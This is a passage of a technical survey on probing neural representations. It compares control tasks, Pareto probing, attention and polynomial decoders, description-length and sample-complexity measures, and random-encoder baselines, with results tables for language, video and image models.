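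Another objection comes from *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which trains a prompt for a language model instead of a separate classifier. This probe got 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points less than on the real task. Judged by that gap, its selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that accuracy on the control task is due to the probe alone. If it were, the probe should do equally well on that task with any representation.

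Hewitt and Liang's own figures support this objection. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control accuracy, which for the same linear probe was 75.7% on an untrained version of ELMo's network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. So selectivity depends on how easily words can be identified from the representation, as well as on the power of the probe.

Pimentel and colleagues propose replacing control tasks with *control functions*, which change the representation but not the labels. For example, a control function can replace BERT's vector for a word, which depends on the sentence, with a vector that is the same in every sentence. The difference in estimated information is what the sentence context contributes. When the label was the type of grammatical relation between two words, BERT's vectors gave higher estimates than fastText's fixed vectors in all eleven languages,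 but the gain was at most 12% of the label's entropy.

Zhu and Rudzicz showed that control tasks and control functions are almost equivalent in theory, because their errors have nearly the same form when both are measured in cross-entropy. In practice, the rank correlation between the two criteria over more than 10,000 probe settings was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz regard this as close agreement because switching one criterion between accuracy and cross-entropy gave correlations of just 0.06 to 0.18. A more natural conclusion may be that all of these criteria rank probes rather differently.

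### How each side handles the other's examples

Hewitt and Liang found that the MLP was much more likely than the linear probe to tag singular proper nouns ending in -s as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." They suspect that the MLP picked up two clues, the plural-looking ending and the word being a name, and combined them into a distinction that ELMo doesn't make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP made fewer errors overall, so a researcher who relies on the linear probe will be misled more often. This doesn't fully address the objection, which was about the source of the errors rather than their number. But Hewitt and Liang's explanation is only a hypothesis, and the MLP was also much better at telling adjectives from nouns inside phrases, which is harder to explain as memorising words.

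The other example compares ELMo with the untrained network. The MLP scored 97.0% on ELMo's second layer and 97.1% on the untrained network, as if training had added nothing. The linear probe scored 96.6% and 96.3%, but its selectivity differed much more, at 31.4 and 20.6. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the MLP wasn't strong enough, and that the linear result shows only that the information is more accessible in ELMo.

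A stronger probe wouldn't help much, because perfect probes would give the same score to all networks that lose no information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that perfect probes would provide insights about language, not representations, and they call for research on *ease of extraction*. Imperfect probes don't avoid the problem either, since they misranked BERT and fastText.

Linear decoders fail on targets like XOR, so a low linear score can mean either that the representation lacks the information or that a linear decoder can't extract it. Stronger decoders can help distinguish these cases. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026), a linear probe on the image encoder DINOv3 did worse at estimating physical quantities as the events shown became more intense. So did a two-layer MLP and a small transformer, which suggests that the linear probe's limitations were probably not the cause.

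*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) recommends linear probes for representations from which information has been subtracted, because a strong decoder can rebuild what the researcher meant to remove. The researchers took representations from models trained on atomic structures and subtracted everything that a linear map could predict from composition (which atoms are present). They then tried to decode the average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. Ridge regression gave an $R^2$ of about −0.003, as intended, while gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, gave 0.68 to 0.95. But the trees were decoding information that was still there, because the subtraction had removed only the linear part.

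A linear probe's success also does not mean that the representation is simple. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a linear probe can succeed on a rich nonlinear expansion of the input, where the target is one of many quantities a linear decoder could read and most of the variation is unrelated to the target. The pretrained encoders they tested fell between such an expansion and a simple linear code. Conversely, if a model packs many features into overlapping directions, a linear probe can fail even though the representation is linear in those features.

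### Accuracy plotted against complexity

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) argues against choosing a single level of decoder power. By the argument about perfect probes, a researcher who cares only about accuracy ends up measuring the sentence rather than the representation. One who cares only about simplicity gets the odd result that the best representation is a *one-hot* vector, which has one entry per vocabulary word and shows only which word it is. This is because a word's identity is the most useful single clue to its part of speech, and a very simple probe can't use much else.

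Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a frontier, and the area under it, the *Pareto hypervolume*, summarises the representation in one number. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and representation A allows an accuracy of 0.6 once complexity reaches 0.2, and 0.9 once it reaches 0.6. Its hypervolume is $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.60$. If B allows 0.7 and 0.8 at the same points, its hypervolume is also 0.60, though B is better for simple probes and A for complex ones. They therefore advise showing the curves along with the number.

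"Pareto Probing" measured a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix and by the matrix's *nuclear norm*, a measure of its overall size. For MLPs, it shuffled the labels and counted how many the probe could memorise. (Selectivity instead gives every occurrence of a word the same label and tests the probe on new sentences.) In part-of-speech tagging, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every nuclear norm in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This was largely because the task was easy, since a plain dictionary lookup already tagged 72% to 87% of words correctly across five languages.

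BERT's advantage over fastText became clear when the probes were trained to predict a harder target, the whole syntax tree. BERT's hypervolume was 0.57 against fastText's 0.40 in English, and 0.51 against 0.38 in Finnish. Marathi was the exception, at 0.25 against 0.27, but its training set has only about 3,000 words. Changing the target therefore separated the representations more than any choice of probe did.

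The frontier still depends on how one measures complexity, which Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues describe as a very open problem. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers another measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the representation.

### A decoder built like the model's own next part

Another option is to match the decoder to what the model itself could extract. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) argues that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component that receives the representation. Under this principle, if the next component is a linear head with a softmax, the probe should be linear. Inside a transformer, attention heads are the only components that take input from several words at once, so a probe for syntax should be an attention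 head.

An attention head computes a weight $w_{ij}$ for every pair of words. The *attentional probe* uses these weights to assign a probability to each possible syntax tree, multiplying the weights along the tree's edges and dividing by the total over all trees:

$$q(\text{tree} \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in \text{tree}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{all trees}} \prod_{(i,j)} w_{ij}}.$$

The probe starts from random weights and learns from labelled syntax trees while the model stays frozen. An English sentence carries an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted 28.0 of them from BERT's best layer, 27.7 from ALBERT's and 25.5 from RoBERTa's, and far fewer from an untrained network. A more restricted version, similar to a structural probe, extracted only 23 bits from the best layer. Earlier studies with such probes therefore probably underestimated how much syntactic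 information an attention head could use.

An attention head may not use all the information it could use. When the formula used the weights of BERT's own heads, no single head came close to producing syntax trees, although the heads might produce them together.

The principle suits comparisons between models built from the same components, such as these three. If one model's next component is an attention head and the other's is a convolution, the principle requires different decoders. The scores then measure what each model could extract from its own representation, but they no longer give a fair comparison of the representations.

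### Decoders that don't depend on the coordinates

Lee and Kondor showed that models with the same outputs can differ by an invertible linear map and a shift at the last layer, and they use this fact to choose a decoder family. If the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, a family should be able to make the same predictions in every coordinate system. So if it contains a function $f(r)$, it should also contain $f(Gr + t)$ for every invertible matrix $G$ and every shift $t$. They also require the family to be shallow, meaning that all its functions are weighted sums of some fixed, finite set of functions. They prove that the only such families of continuous functions, apart from the one containing only zero, are the polynomials up to some degree, where degree 1 gives linear decoders with a constant.

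Examples with a single number $r$ show why functions other than polynomials are ruled out. Shifting $\mathrm{ReLU}(r)$ gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(r-1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(r-2)$ and so on, each with its bend in a different place, and no finite set of functions can produce them all as weighted sums. Stretching $\sin r$ gives $\sin 2r$, $\sin 3r$ and so on, which no finite set can produce either. But shifting or stretching $r^2$ gives $(ar+b)^2 = a^2r^2 + 2abr + b^2$, which is always a weighted sum of $r^2$, $r$ and 1.

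The theorem gives less reason to avoid MLPs than it may seem. An MLP with a fixed number of units can also handle any change of coordinates, because its first layer can absorb $G$ and $t$. It fails the other requirement because the sum of two such MLPs generally needs twice as many units. Someone who doesn't accept this definition of "shallow" can still use an MLP. Lee and Kondor also suggest that middle layers may need other families.

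Full degree-2 decoders are large. For a representation with 768 numbers, they have 296,065 coefficients, compared with 769 for a linear one. Lee and Kondor therefore also use a *rank-1* version, which multiplies just two linear functions and adds a third:

$$f(r) = (v_1 \cdot r + b_1)(v_2 \cdot r + b_2) + w \cdot r + c.$$

They tested it on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, meaning both are singular or both are plural. This is the XOR problem again. They first trained 30 linear probes for properties of single words, applied them to both words, and gave the 60 scores to a second decoder. The table shows its performance on three sizes of the language model Pythia. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

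| Model | Linear | Rank-1, degree 2 | Full degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 |

The rank-1 decoder scored 16.8 to 20.0 points higher than the linear one. The full version gained less because it overfitted, scoring almost perfectly on its training data. These gains are probably near the upper end of what a degree-2 decoder can add, since Lee and Kondor chose a target that depends on a product by construction. All three decoders rank the models in the same order.

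### Three types of video model and intuitive physics

The order of the models changed a great deal in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026), which compared three types of frozen video model. V-JEPA learns by predicting the representation of hidden parts of a video, VideoMAE by reconstructing the hidden pixels, and LTX-Video by removing noise to generate videos. The decoders predicted whether the events in a video are physically possible.

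One benchmark, IntPhys2, has 253 scenes with two possible and two impossible clips each. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips get higher scores than both impossible ones, which would happen one time in six with random scores. For the other, MVP, Punzo and colleagues selected 4,943 pairs of nearly identical videos, one plausible and one not, and turned the original questions into yes-or-no labels. A pair counts as correct only if the decoder gets both videos right, which would happen a quarter of the time with independent guesses. Punzo and colleagues used 60% of each benchmark for training and 20% each for validation and testing, and they kept all the clips from a scene or pair in the same set.

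They trained linear and MLP probes on the average of all token vectors. A third probe, the *temporal attentive probe*, received the separate vectors and had one layer of self-attention and one of attention pooling. They took the vectors from four depths in each model and, for LTX-Video, also at ten noise levels. The table gives the best result, in percent, for the largest version of each model, averaged over three training runs.

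| Model | IntPhys2: linear | MLP | Attentive | MVP: linear | MLP | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

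On MVP, LTX-Video has the highest linear score and the lowest attentive score. On IntPhys2, VideoMAE goes from last place to first.

Model size doesn't explain the attentive probe's results well. LTX-Video has 13 billion parameters and the others have 0.6 to 1.9 billion, yet it comes last on both benchmarks. Punzo and colleagues also compared versions of V-JEPA and VideoMAE with about 300 million parameters each and a smaller LTX-Video with 2 billion. With the attentive probe, most differences were not statistically significant. The exceptions were that V-JEPA and VideoMAE differed on MVP, and LTX-Video scored lower than several of the others on both benchmarks. Within a family, bigger models weren't consistently better. The training data still differed, so the results don't isolate the effect of the training objective.

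Two controls tested whether the probes relied on motion. Repeating a single frame for the whole clip cut the attentive scores on MVP by 72 to 84 points, so still images weren't enough. Shuffling the frames cut them by 14 to 49 points. On IntPhys2, shuffling did not change V-JEPA 2.1's linear or attentive scores, so some of the success there may come from clues that don't depend on the order of events.

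For the third control, Punzo and colleagues retrained the attentive probe with labels shuffled within each pair or scene. Its score on MVP fell to between 9% and 17%, and its accuracy on single videos fell to about 50%. They take this as evidence that the high scores aren't due to the probe's capacity alone. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because any probe trained on shuffled labels would fall to chance on new videos, however powerful it was. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, by contrast, the same words recur in the test set, so a powerful probe can use what it has memorised. The attentive probe may still have learned much of the physics itself, from details of motion that any reasonable video encoder preserves.

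### What a reversed ranking means

Some of the reversals could be noise. The IntPhys2 test set has only 51 scenes, so a score of 73.9% has a standard error of about 6 points from the choice of scenes alone. V-JEPA 2's score with the attentive decoder also had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across training runs. VideoMAE's lead over V-JEPA 2 is therefore uncertain, though its 25-point lead over LTX-Video is probably real. The MVP results are more reliable because they use 989 test pairs, but LTX-Video's lead over V-JEPA 2 with a linear decoder is only 2.3 points. LTX-Video's score is also the best of 40 combinations of depth and noise level, while the other models were tested at only four depths.

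The reversal between LTX-Video and VideoMAE on MVP is much clearer. LTX-Video leads by 14.4 points with the linear probe and by 3.9 with the MLP, which both receive averaged vectors, but trails by 8.9 with the attentive probe, which can use the separate vectors. VideoMAE's advantage therefore probably lies in details that averaging removes, although the attentive probe is also more powerful in other ways. V-JEPA already overtakes LTX-Video with the MLP, by 19 points, so its averaged vectors seem to hold much more nonlinearly encoded information about plausibility than LTX-Video's do.

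Rankings often stay the same when the probe is stronger. Belinkov mentions several language studies in which stronger probes raised the scores but kept the ranking. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed ahead of LLaMA2-7B when nonlinear probes replaced linear ones. *GENEB* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes on 11 models of DNA, and the two probes' rankings agreed strongly on 12 of 13 tasks. On the remaining task, the models' scores were so close that their order was mostly noise. The MLP raised the average score by only 0.011 on a scale where 1 is perfect, whereas on MVP an MLP added as many as 40 points. There was little extra information for the MLP to find in the DNA models, so it could do little to change their ranking.

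When changing the decoder reverses a ranking, neither result refutes the other, as in the two-bit example. But the researcher can't say that one model simply contains more information about the target. V-JEPA's 95.0% shows that its representation contains a lot of information about plausibility, but LTX-Video's 83.0% doesn't show that its representation lacks the information needed to score higher. The choice of model depends on the intended use. For judging plausibility in videos like MVP's, someone who plans to put a linear classifier on averaged vectors has reason to prefer LTX-Video to VideoMAE, while someone who can use an attentive decoder has reason to prefer VideoMAE.

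## Can the amount of training data needed replace accuracy?

A decoder can reach the same final accuracy on two representations but need more labelled examples on one than on the other. Suppose model A's representation contains only the ball's column, while model B's contains the column and 767 numbers about the background. A linear decoder on A has one weight and one constant, so two labelled pictures with the ball in different columns are enough to find both. On B it has 768 weights and one constant, so without a penalty on large weights it generally needs 769 labelled pictures. With 6,000 training pictures, both decoders predict the column perfectly.

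Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, argue that the best representation is the one from which a decoder learns the task most efficiently, since labels cost money. Something similar happens when whole models are trained further. Mao and colleagues took two versions of the language model OLMo that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. (This training changed the models themselves, so it isn't a test of frozen representations.)

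### Sending labels to someone who has the representations

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov measure this efficiency in bits. Alice has $n$ representations and their labels. Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had the same decoder $q$, sending the label $y$ of a representation $r$ would take $-\log_2 q(y \mid r)$ bits, so the whole message would take $n$ times the decoder's cross-entropy. But Bob doesn't have a trained decoder, so the message must also convey one, directly or indirectly. The *minimum description length* (MDL) is the length of the shortest such message. In practice, researchers calculate the message length for a particular code.

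In the *online code*, Alice never sends Bob the decoder's weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the decoder's design, starting weights and training procedure, and they divide the labels into blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$.

1. Alice sends the first block without a decoder, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ categories.
2. Alice and Bob each train the decoder on the labels sent so far. They end up with identical decoders because they start from the same weights and use the same data.
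3. Alice uses this decoder to send the next block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has all the labels.

The total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 q_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid r_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the decoder's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. Nobody has to send anything. The researcher trains the decoder on larger and larger parts of the data and adds up its losses on the block that follows each part.

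This example uses 1,600 labelled pictures and invented losses, in bits per label. The target is which of the four strips contains the ball.

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Loss on A | Bits for A | Loss on B | Bits for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.4 | 280 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.4 | 160 | 0.8 | 320 |
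| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.3 | 240 | 0.3 | 240 |
| Total | | | 780 | | 1,220 |

Suppose that after training on all 1,600 labels, both decoders have an accuracy of 92% and a cross-entropy of 0.25 bits. The code for B is still 440 bits longer because its decoder learned more slowly. Encoding all the labels with either final decoder would take only $1{,}600 \times 0.25 = 400$ bits. Voita and Titov interpret the remaining bits, 380 for A and 820 for B, as the number needed to describe the decoder.

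The *variational code* sends the decoder explicitly. Sending every weight to many decimal places would be wasteful, so Alice sends each one only as precisely as the labels require. She and Bob agree on a prior distribution $p_0$ over the weights, and training finds the distribution $\rho$ that minimises

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, p_0) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 q_\theta(y_i \mid r_i)\right].$$

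The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits needed to describe the decoder, and the second is the number needed to describe the labels. If the prior for a weight is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, narrowing the weight to 1 ± 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, and narrowing it to 1 ± 0.01 takes 6.6. A weight the decoder doesn't need can keep its prior distribution, which takes no bits.

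### Real and arbitrary labels

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which each word has an arbitrary part-of-speech tag. They used an MLP with two layers of 1,000 units on three layers of ELMo. Layer 0 represents each word without its context. Each cell gives the result for the real tags and then for the arbitrary ones. Code lengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code | Variational code |
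|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

On layer 0, the decoder was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones, but the online code for the arbitrary tags was 75% longer because the decoder needed many examples to memorise them. The arbitrary tags also needed a larger decoder under the variational code, whose training method removes units that add more to the code's length than they save. On layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the decoder's two layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the arbitrary ones.

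Voita and Titov also varied the decoder, using one or two layers with 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags in eight of the ten settings, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length. The gap in code length between real and arbitrary tags was less stable. On layer 1, the online code for the real tags stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits, but the code for the arbitrary tags ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits.

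The two codes don't always agree either. On seven language tasks, including part-of-speech tagging with the real tags, both codes were usually shorter for the trained ELMo than for a version with random weights above layer 0. The exception was coreference on layer 2, where the random version had a slightly shorter variational code (54.3 kilobits against 56.8) but a clearly longer online code (65 against 55).

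### The loss-data curve

Whitney and colleagues object that both accuracy and code length depend on the size of the dataset. They plot a *loss-data curve*, with the number of labelled examples on the horizontal axis and the decoder's loss on new data on the vertical axis. The curve normally falls steeply at first and then flattens out. The usual test loss is the height of the curve at the size of the dataset, and the online code length is roughly the area under the curve up to that point.

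If two loss curves cross, which representation has the lower loss depends on the number of training labels. The areas under the curves can also change order, but later. Suppose that in the example above, the loss on A stays at 0.30 bits after the first 1,600 labels while the loss on B falls to 0.25. B's code then grows by 0.05 bits less per label than A's, so B makes up its 440-bit deficit after another 8,800 labels and has the shorter code from then on.

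Whitney and colleagues give an extreme version of the earlier two-bit example. An input consists of $d$ random bits, and the label says whether the number of ones in some fixed, unknown subset of them is odd. One representation is a noisy copy of the label that is wrong, say, 10% of the time. The other is the raw input. The noisy label gives 90% accuracy however many examples there are. With the raw input, each example is a linear equation (modulo 2) for the unknown subset, so a decoder that solves such equations can find the subset once it has $d$ independent ones. If $d = 100$, this decoder is practically guessing after 50 examples, but after 120 it has a more than 99.9999% chance of being perfect.

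### Surplus description length and ε sample complexity

Their remedy is to fix a target loss $\varepsilon$ instead of the size of the dataset. Let $L(i)$ be the expected loss on new data after training on $i$ examples. The *ε sample complexity* is the smallest number of examples with which the decoder reaches the target:

$$\varepsilon\mathrm{SC} = \min\{\, n : L(n) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The *surplus description length* (SDL) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height $\varepsilon$:

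$$\mathrm{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big).$$

In the invented example, a target of 0.4 bits gives a sample complexity of 400 labels for A and 800 for B, and a surplus of 220 bits for A and 660 for B. Larger datasets don't change these numbers if the loss stays at or below the target. If the loss never reaches the target, the researcher can report only a lower bound, which shows that there were too few labels.

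Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of the handwritten digits in MNIST. The first came from a small network trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, the second was the raw pixels, and the third was eight numbers from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits. The decoder was an MLP. Losses, code lengths and SDL are in nats, and the target for the last two rows is 0.1.

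| Labels | Measure | CIFAR-10 network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Loss | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 60 | Code length | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| 31,936 | Loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 31,936 | Code length | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| 31,936 | SDL | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |
| 31,936 | ε sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |

With 60 labels, the autoencoder had the lowest loss and the shortest code. With 31,936 labels, it had the highest loss, and the CIFAR-10 network was best on every measure. The ranking of ELMo's layers for predicting parts of speech also changed with the number of labels. Layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 labels (885 nats, against 1,009 for layer 1) and by far the longest with 474,838 (92,403 against 52,649).

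The new measures still require choosing a target loss $\varepsilon$, and the ranking can depend on it. With a target of 0.8 on the digits, the autoencoder would have needed at most 60 labels and the CIFAR-10 network more than 60, assuming that extra labels never make the loss worse. With a target of 0.1, the order is reversed. A researcher who knows how good the decoder has to be can justify a target loss more easily than an arbitrary dataset size. For other cases, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its validation loss as the target.

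Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace $\varepsilon$ with the test loss that training actually achieves:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = L_{\text{online}} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}.$$

This measure needs neither a target nor unlimited data. In the invented example, it gives 380 bits for A and 820 for B if the test loss is 0.25 bits. Donoway and colleagues developed it for fine-tuning, to distinguish training that brings out an ability the model already has from training that teaches a new one. Ranking frozen representations by this measure alone would be risky. Donoway and colleagues show that it is about zero for random labels, because there is nothing to learn, and a representation with no information about the labels would score about zero for the same reason. A low value is therefore a good sign only if the test loss is also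 low.

### Model evidence

A Bayesian version scores a representation together with a decoder family. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use the *model evidence*, which is the probability of all the labels averaged over every decoder in the family, weighted by the prior:

$$p(y_{1:n} \mid r_{1:n}) = \int p_0(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} q_\theta(y_i \mid r_i)\, d\theta.$$

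Suppose the labels are ten yes-or-no answers, and the family consists of 1,024 equally likely rules that each predict all ten with certainty. If only one rule gets them all right, the evidence is 1/1,024, or 10 bits, the same as sending the answers one by one. If 256 rules get them all right, the evidence is 1/4, or 2 bits. The penalty therefore depends on the share of the family that fits badly, not on the family's size.

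By the chain rule of probability, the evidence is the product of each label's probability given the earlier labels, so $-\log_2$ of the evidence is the length of an online code in which a Bayesian decoder updates after every label. The variational code length is an upper bound on the same number.

Immer and colleagues give each representation the decoder family with the highest evidence, choosing among linear decoders and MLPs with different penalties on large weights. Across 28 language tasks, random vectors never beat trained representations. This is a fairly easy test, because the vectors were pure noise, whereas the output of an untrained network still depends on the sentence. FastText had higher evidence than BERT for the tense of a word, and in Turkish for all the word-level tasks. The evidence also reflects how easily a decoder can learn to use the information, so fastText can have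 higher evidence even though BERT must contain at least as much information.

Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, also avoid choosing a single decoder in advance. They train linear decoders and MLPs side by side and combine their predictions for each new label, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. A simple decoder can then get most of the weight when few labels have been seen, and a larger one can get most of it later. Li and colleagues ranked six image encoders on each of 19 tasks. A ResNet-50 trained with labels came third on average by linear accuracy, fifth by the best MLP's accuracy and sixth by code length. DINO was first on all three, but its lead over BYOL was not statistically significant.

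For a linear decoder that predicts a number, the evidence has an exact formula. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, assume that the weights have variance $1/\alpha$ and the errors variance $1/\beta$. With the $n$ representations, each of $d$ numbers, in the rows of $X$,

$$\ln p(y \mid X) = \frac n2 \ln\frac{\beta}{2\pi} + \frac d2 \ln \alpha - \frac \beta 2 \lVert Xm - y\rVert^2 - \frac\alpha2 \lVert m \rVert^2 - \frac12 \ln\lvert \alpha I + \beta X^\top X\rvert,$$

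where $m$ contains the weights that ridge regression would find with a penalty of $\lambda = \alpha/\beta$. You and colleagues choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that maximise this expression, which took at most three rounds of updates in their experiments. They handle categories in the same way as ridge regression does. Their aim was to predict which model would do best after fine-tuning, and the calculation was up to 3,000 times faster than fine-tuning the models.

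### Current use and cost

Of these measures, description length is used most directly in recent probing studies. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to study gender information in language models, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) also trains an MDL probe. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) compares languages with different amounts of data, so it divides the length of the uniform code by that of the online code. In the example with the four strips, this ratio is $3{,}200/780 = 4.1$ for A and 2.6 for B. Surplus description length appears in recent work on other questions. Donoway and colleagues modify it to study fine-tuning, and Finzi and colleagues cite it as related to one of their methods for estimating the structure in training data.

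The online code takes little compute once the representations are stored. Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the data. The training sets smaller than the full dataset add up to about 100% of it, so if training time grows in proportion to the data, the code takes about as long as training one decoder on everything. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) avoids retraining by updating a single decoder continuously and mixing in older examples. The variational code needs a special decoder, which Voita and Titov trained for 200 passes through the data. Whitney and colleagues computed a precise loss-data curve for ELMo in about an hour on one graphics processor, and the curves for the digits in minutes.

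Many researchers report accuracy for several amounts of data. *SOTER* (2026) compares frozen models of signals from wearable sensors using between 1% and 100% of the labels. SOTER came first at every level, leading by 5 F1 points at 1%, so the choice of dataset size didn't affect which model won. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trains probes on 1 to 256 labelled documents per class and averages their accuracy over the logarithm of that number. Going from 1 label to 2 then counts as much as going from 128 to 256, whereas in a code length every label counts equally and the largest blocks can dominate the total. The logarithmic average therefore suits someone who expects to have only a few labels.

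## What should a decoder's score be compared with?

Suppose a linear decoder on model A predicts the ball's column with an $R^2$ of 0.6. Whether that is a good score depends on the pictures. If the light usually came from the side where the ball lay, a decoder given only the brightness of each side might reach 0.5, and A's score would be weak evidence that A locates balls. If the pictures were so blurred that even the best possible predictor could reach only 0.62, A's representation would have kept nearly all the information the pictures contain about the ball's column.

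Accuracy has the same problem. A table that gives every English word its most frequent part of speech is right about 90% of the time, so a probe with 93% accuracy is only about three percentage points better.

### Untrained networks

A decoder's score can be compared with the score from a *random encoder*, an untrained network with the same architecture as the model. The researcher freezes this network's random weights and trains the same kind of decoder on its representations. This second decoder's score cannot be due to the model's training.

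*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) tried this with LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and keep a running state. MLPs with 1,000 units used the state at each word to predict the word's part of speech and its *supertag*, one of 1,327 labels for how the word combines with its neighbours. The table gives the MLPs' accuracy in percent when trained on all the training labels and on 1% of them. The untrained row shows the better of two networks.

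| Predictor | Part of speech, all labels | 1% | Supertag, all labels | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag of each word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| LSTM trained to reproduce its input sentence | 91.8 | 80.1 | 83.2 | 66.8 |
| LSTM language model, reading in both directions | 96.7 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 83.9 |

With all the labels, the untrained network scored within 3 points of the language model on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags, and it beat the network that had learned to reproduce sentences. With 1% of the labels, it scored lower than the lookup table.

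An LSTM with random weights still combines the current word and its neighbours into its state in a consistent way, so a decoder with enough labels can memorise which combinations of words go with which tag. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training MLPs to identify nearby words from the state. The MLPs did better with the untrained LSTMs' states than with those of any trained LSTM, so retaining more information about neighbouring words can't explain why the language model does better at tagging.

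Wieting and Kiela (2019) found in *No Training Required* that training added even less to vectors for whole sentences. They passed pretrained word vectors through random networks and trained logistic regression on the results for ten tasks, such as judging sentiment. On average, the best random encoder scored 1.7 points below InferSent, which was trained on labelled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train. The comparison is a little unfair to SkipThought, which used older word vectors. The random encoders also benefited from training, because the pretrained word vectors they used already contained a lot of information.

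More dimensions also raised scores. A decoder identified a question's type 81.5% of the time from pooled word vectors with 300 numbers, and 88.8% of the time when each word vector was randomly projected to 4,096 numbers before pooling. Wieting and Kiela cite Thomas Cover's result that a nonlinear map into more dimensions makes it more likely that a linear decoder can separate the categories. For example, a wide enough layer of random ReLU units almost always lets a linear decoder solve the XOR problem. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend a random baseline with as many dimensions as the trained encoder. Training made more difference when word order mattered. When the task was to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped, SkipThought scored 69.4% and the best random encoder 62.9%, while guessing would score 50%.

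### Baselines from the input alone

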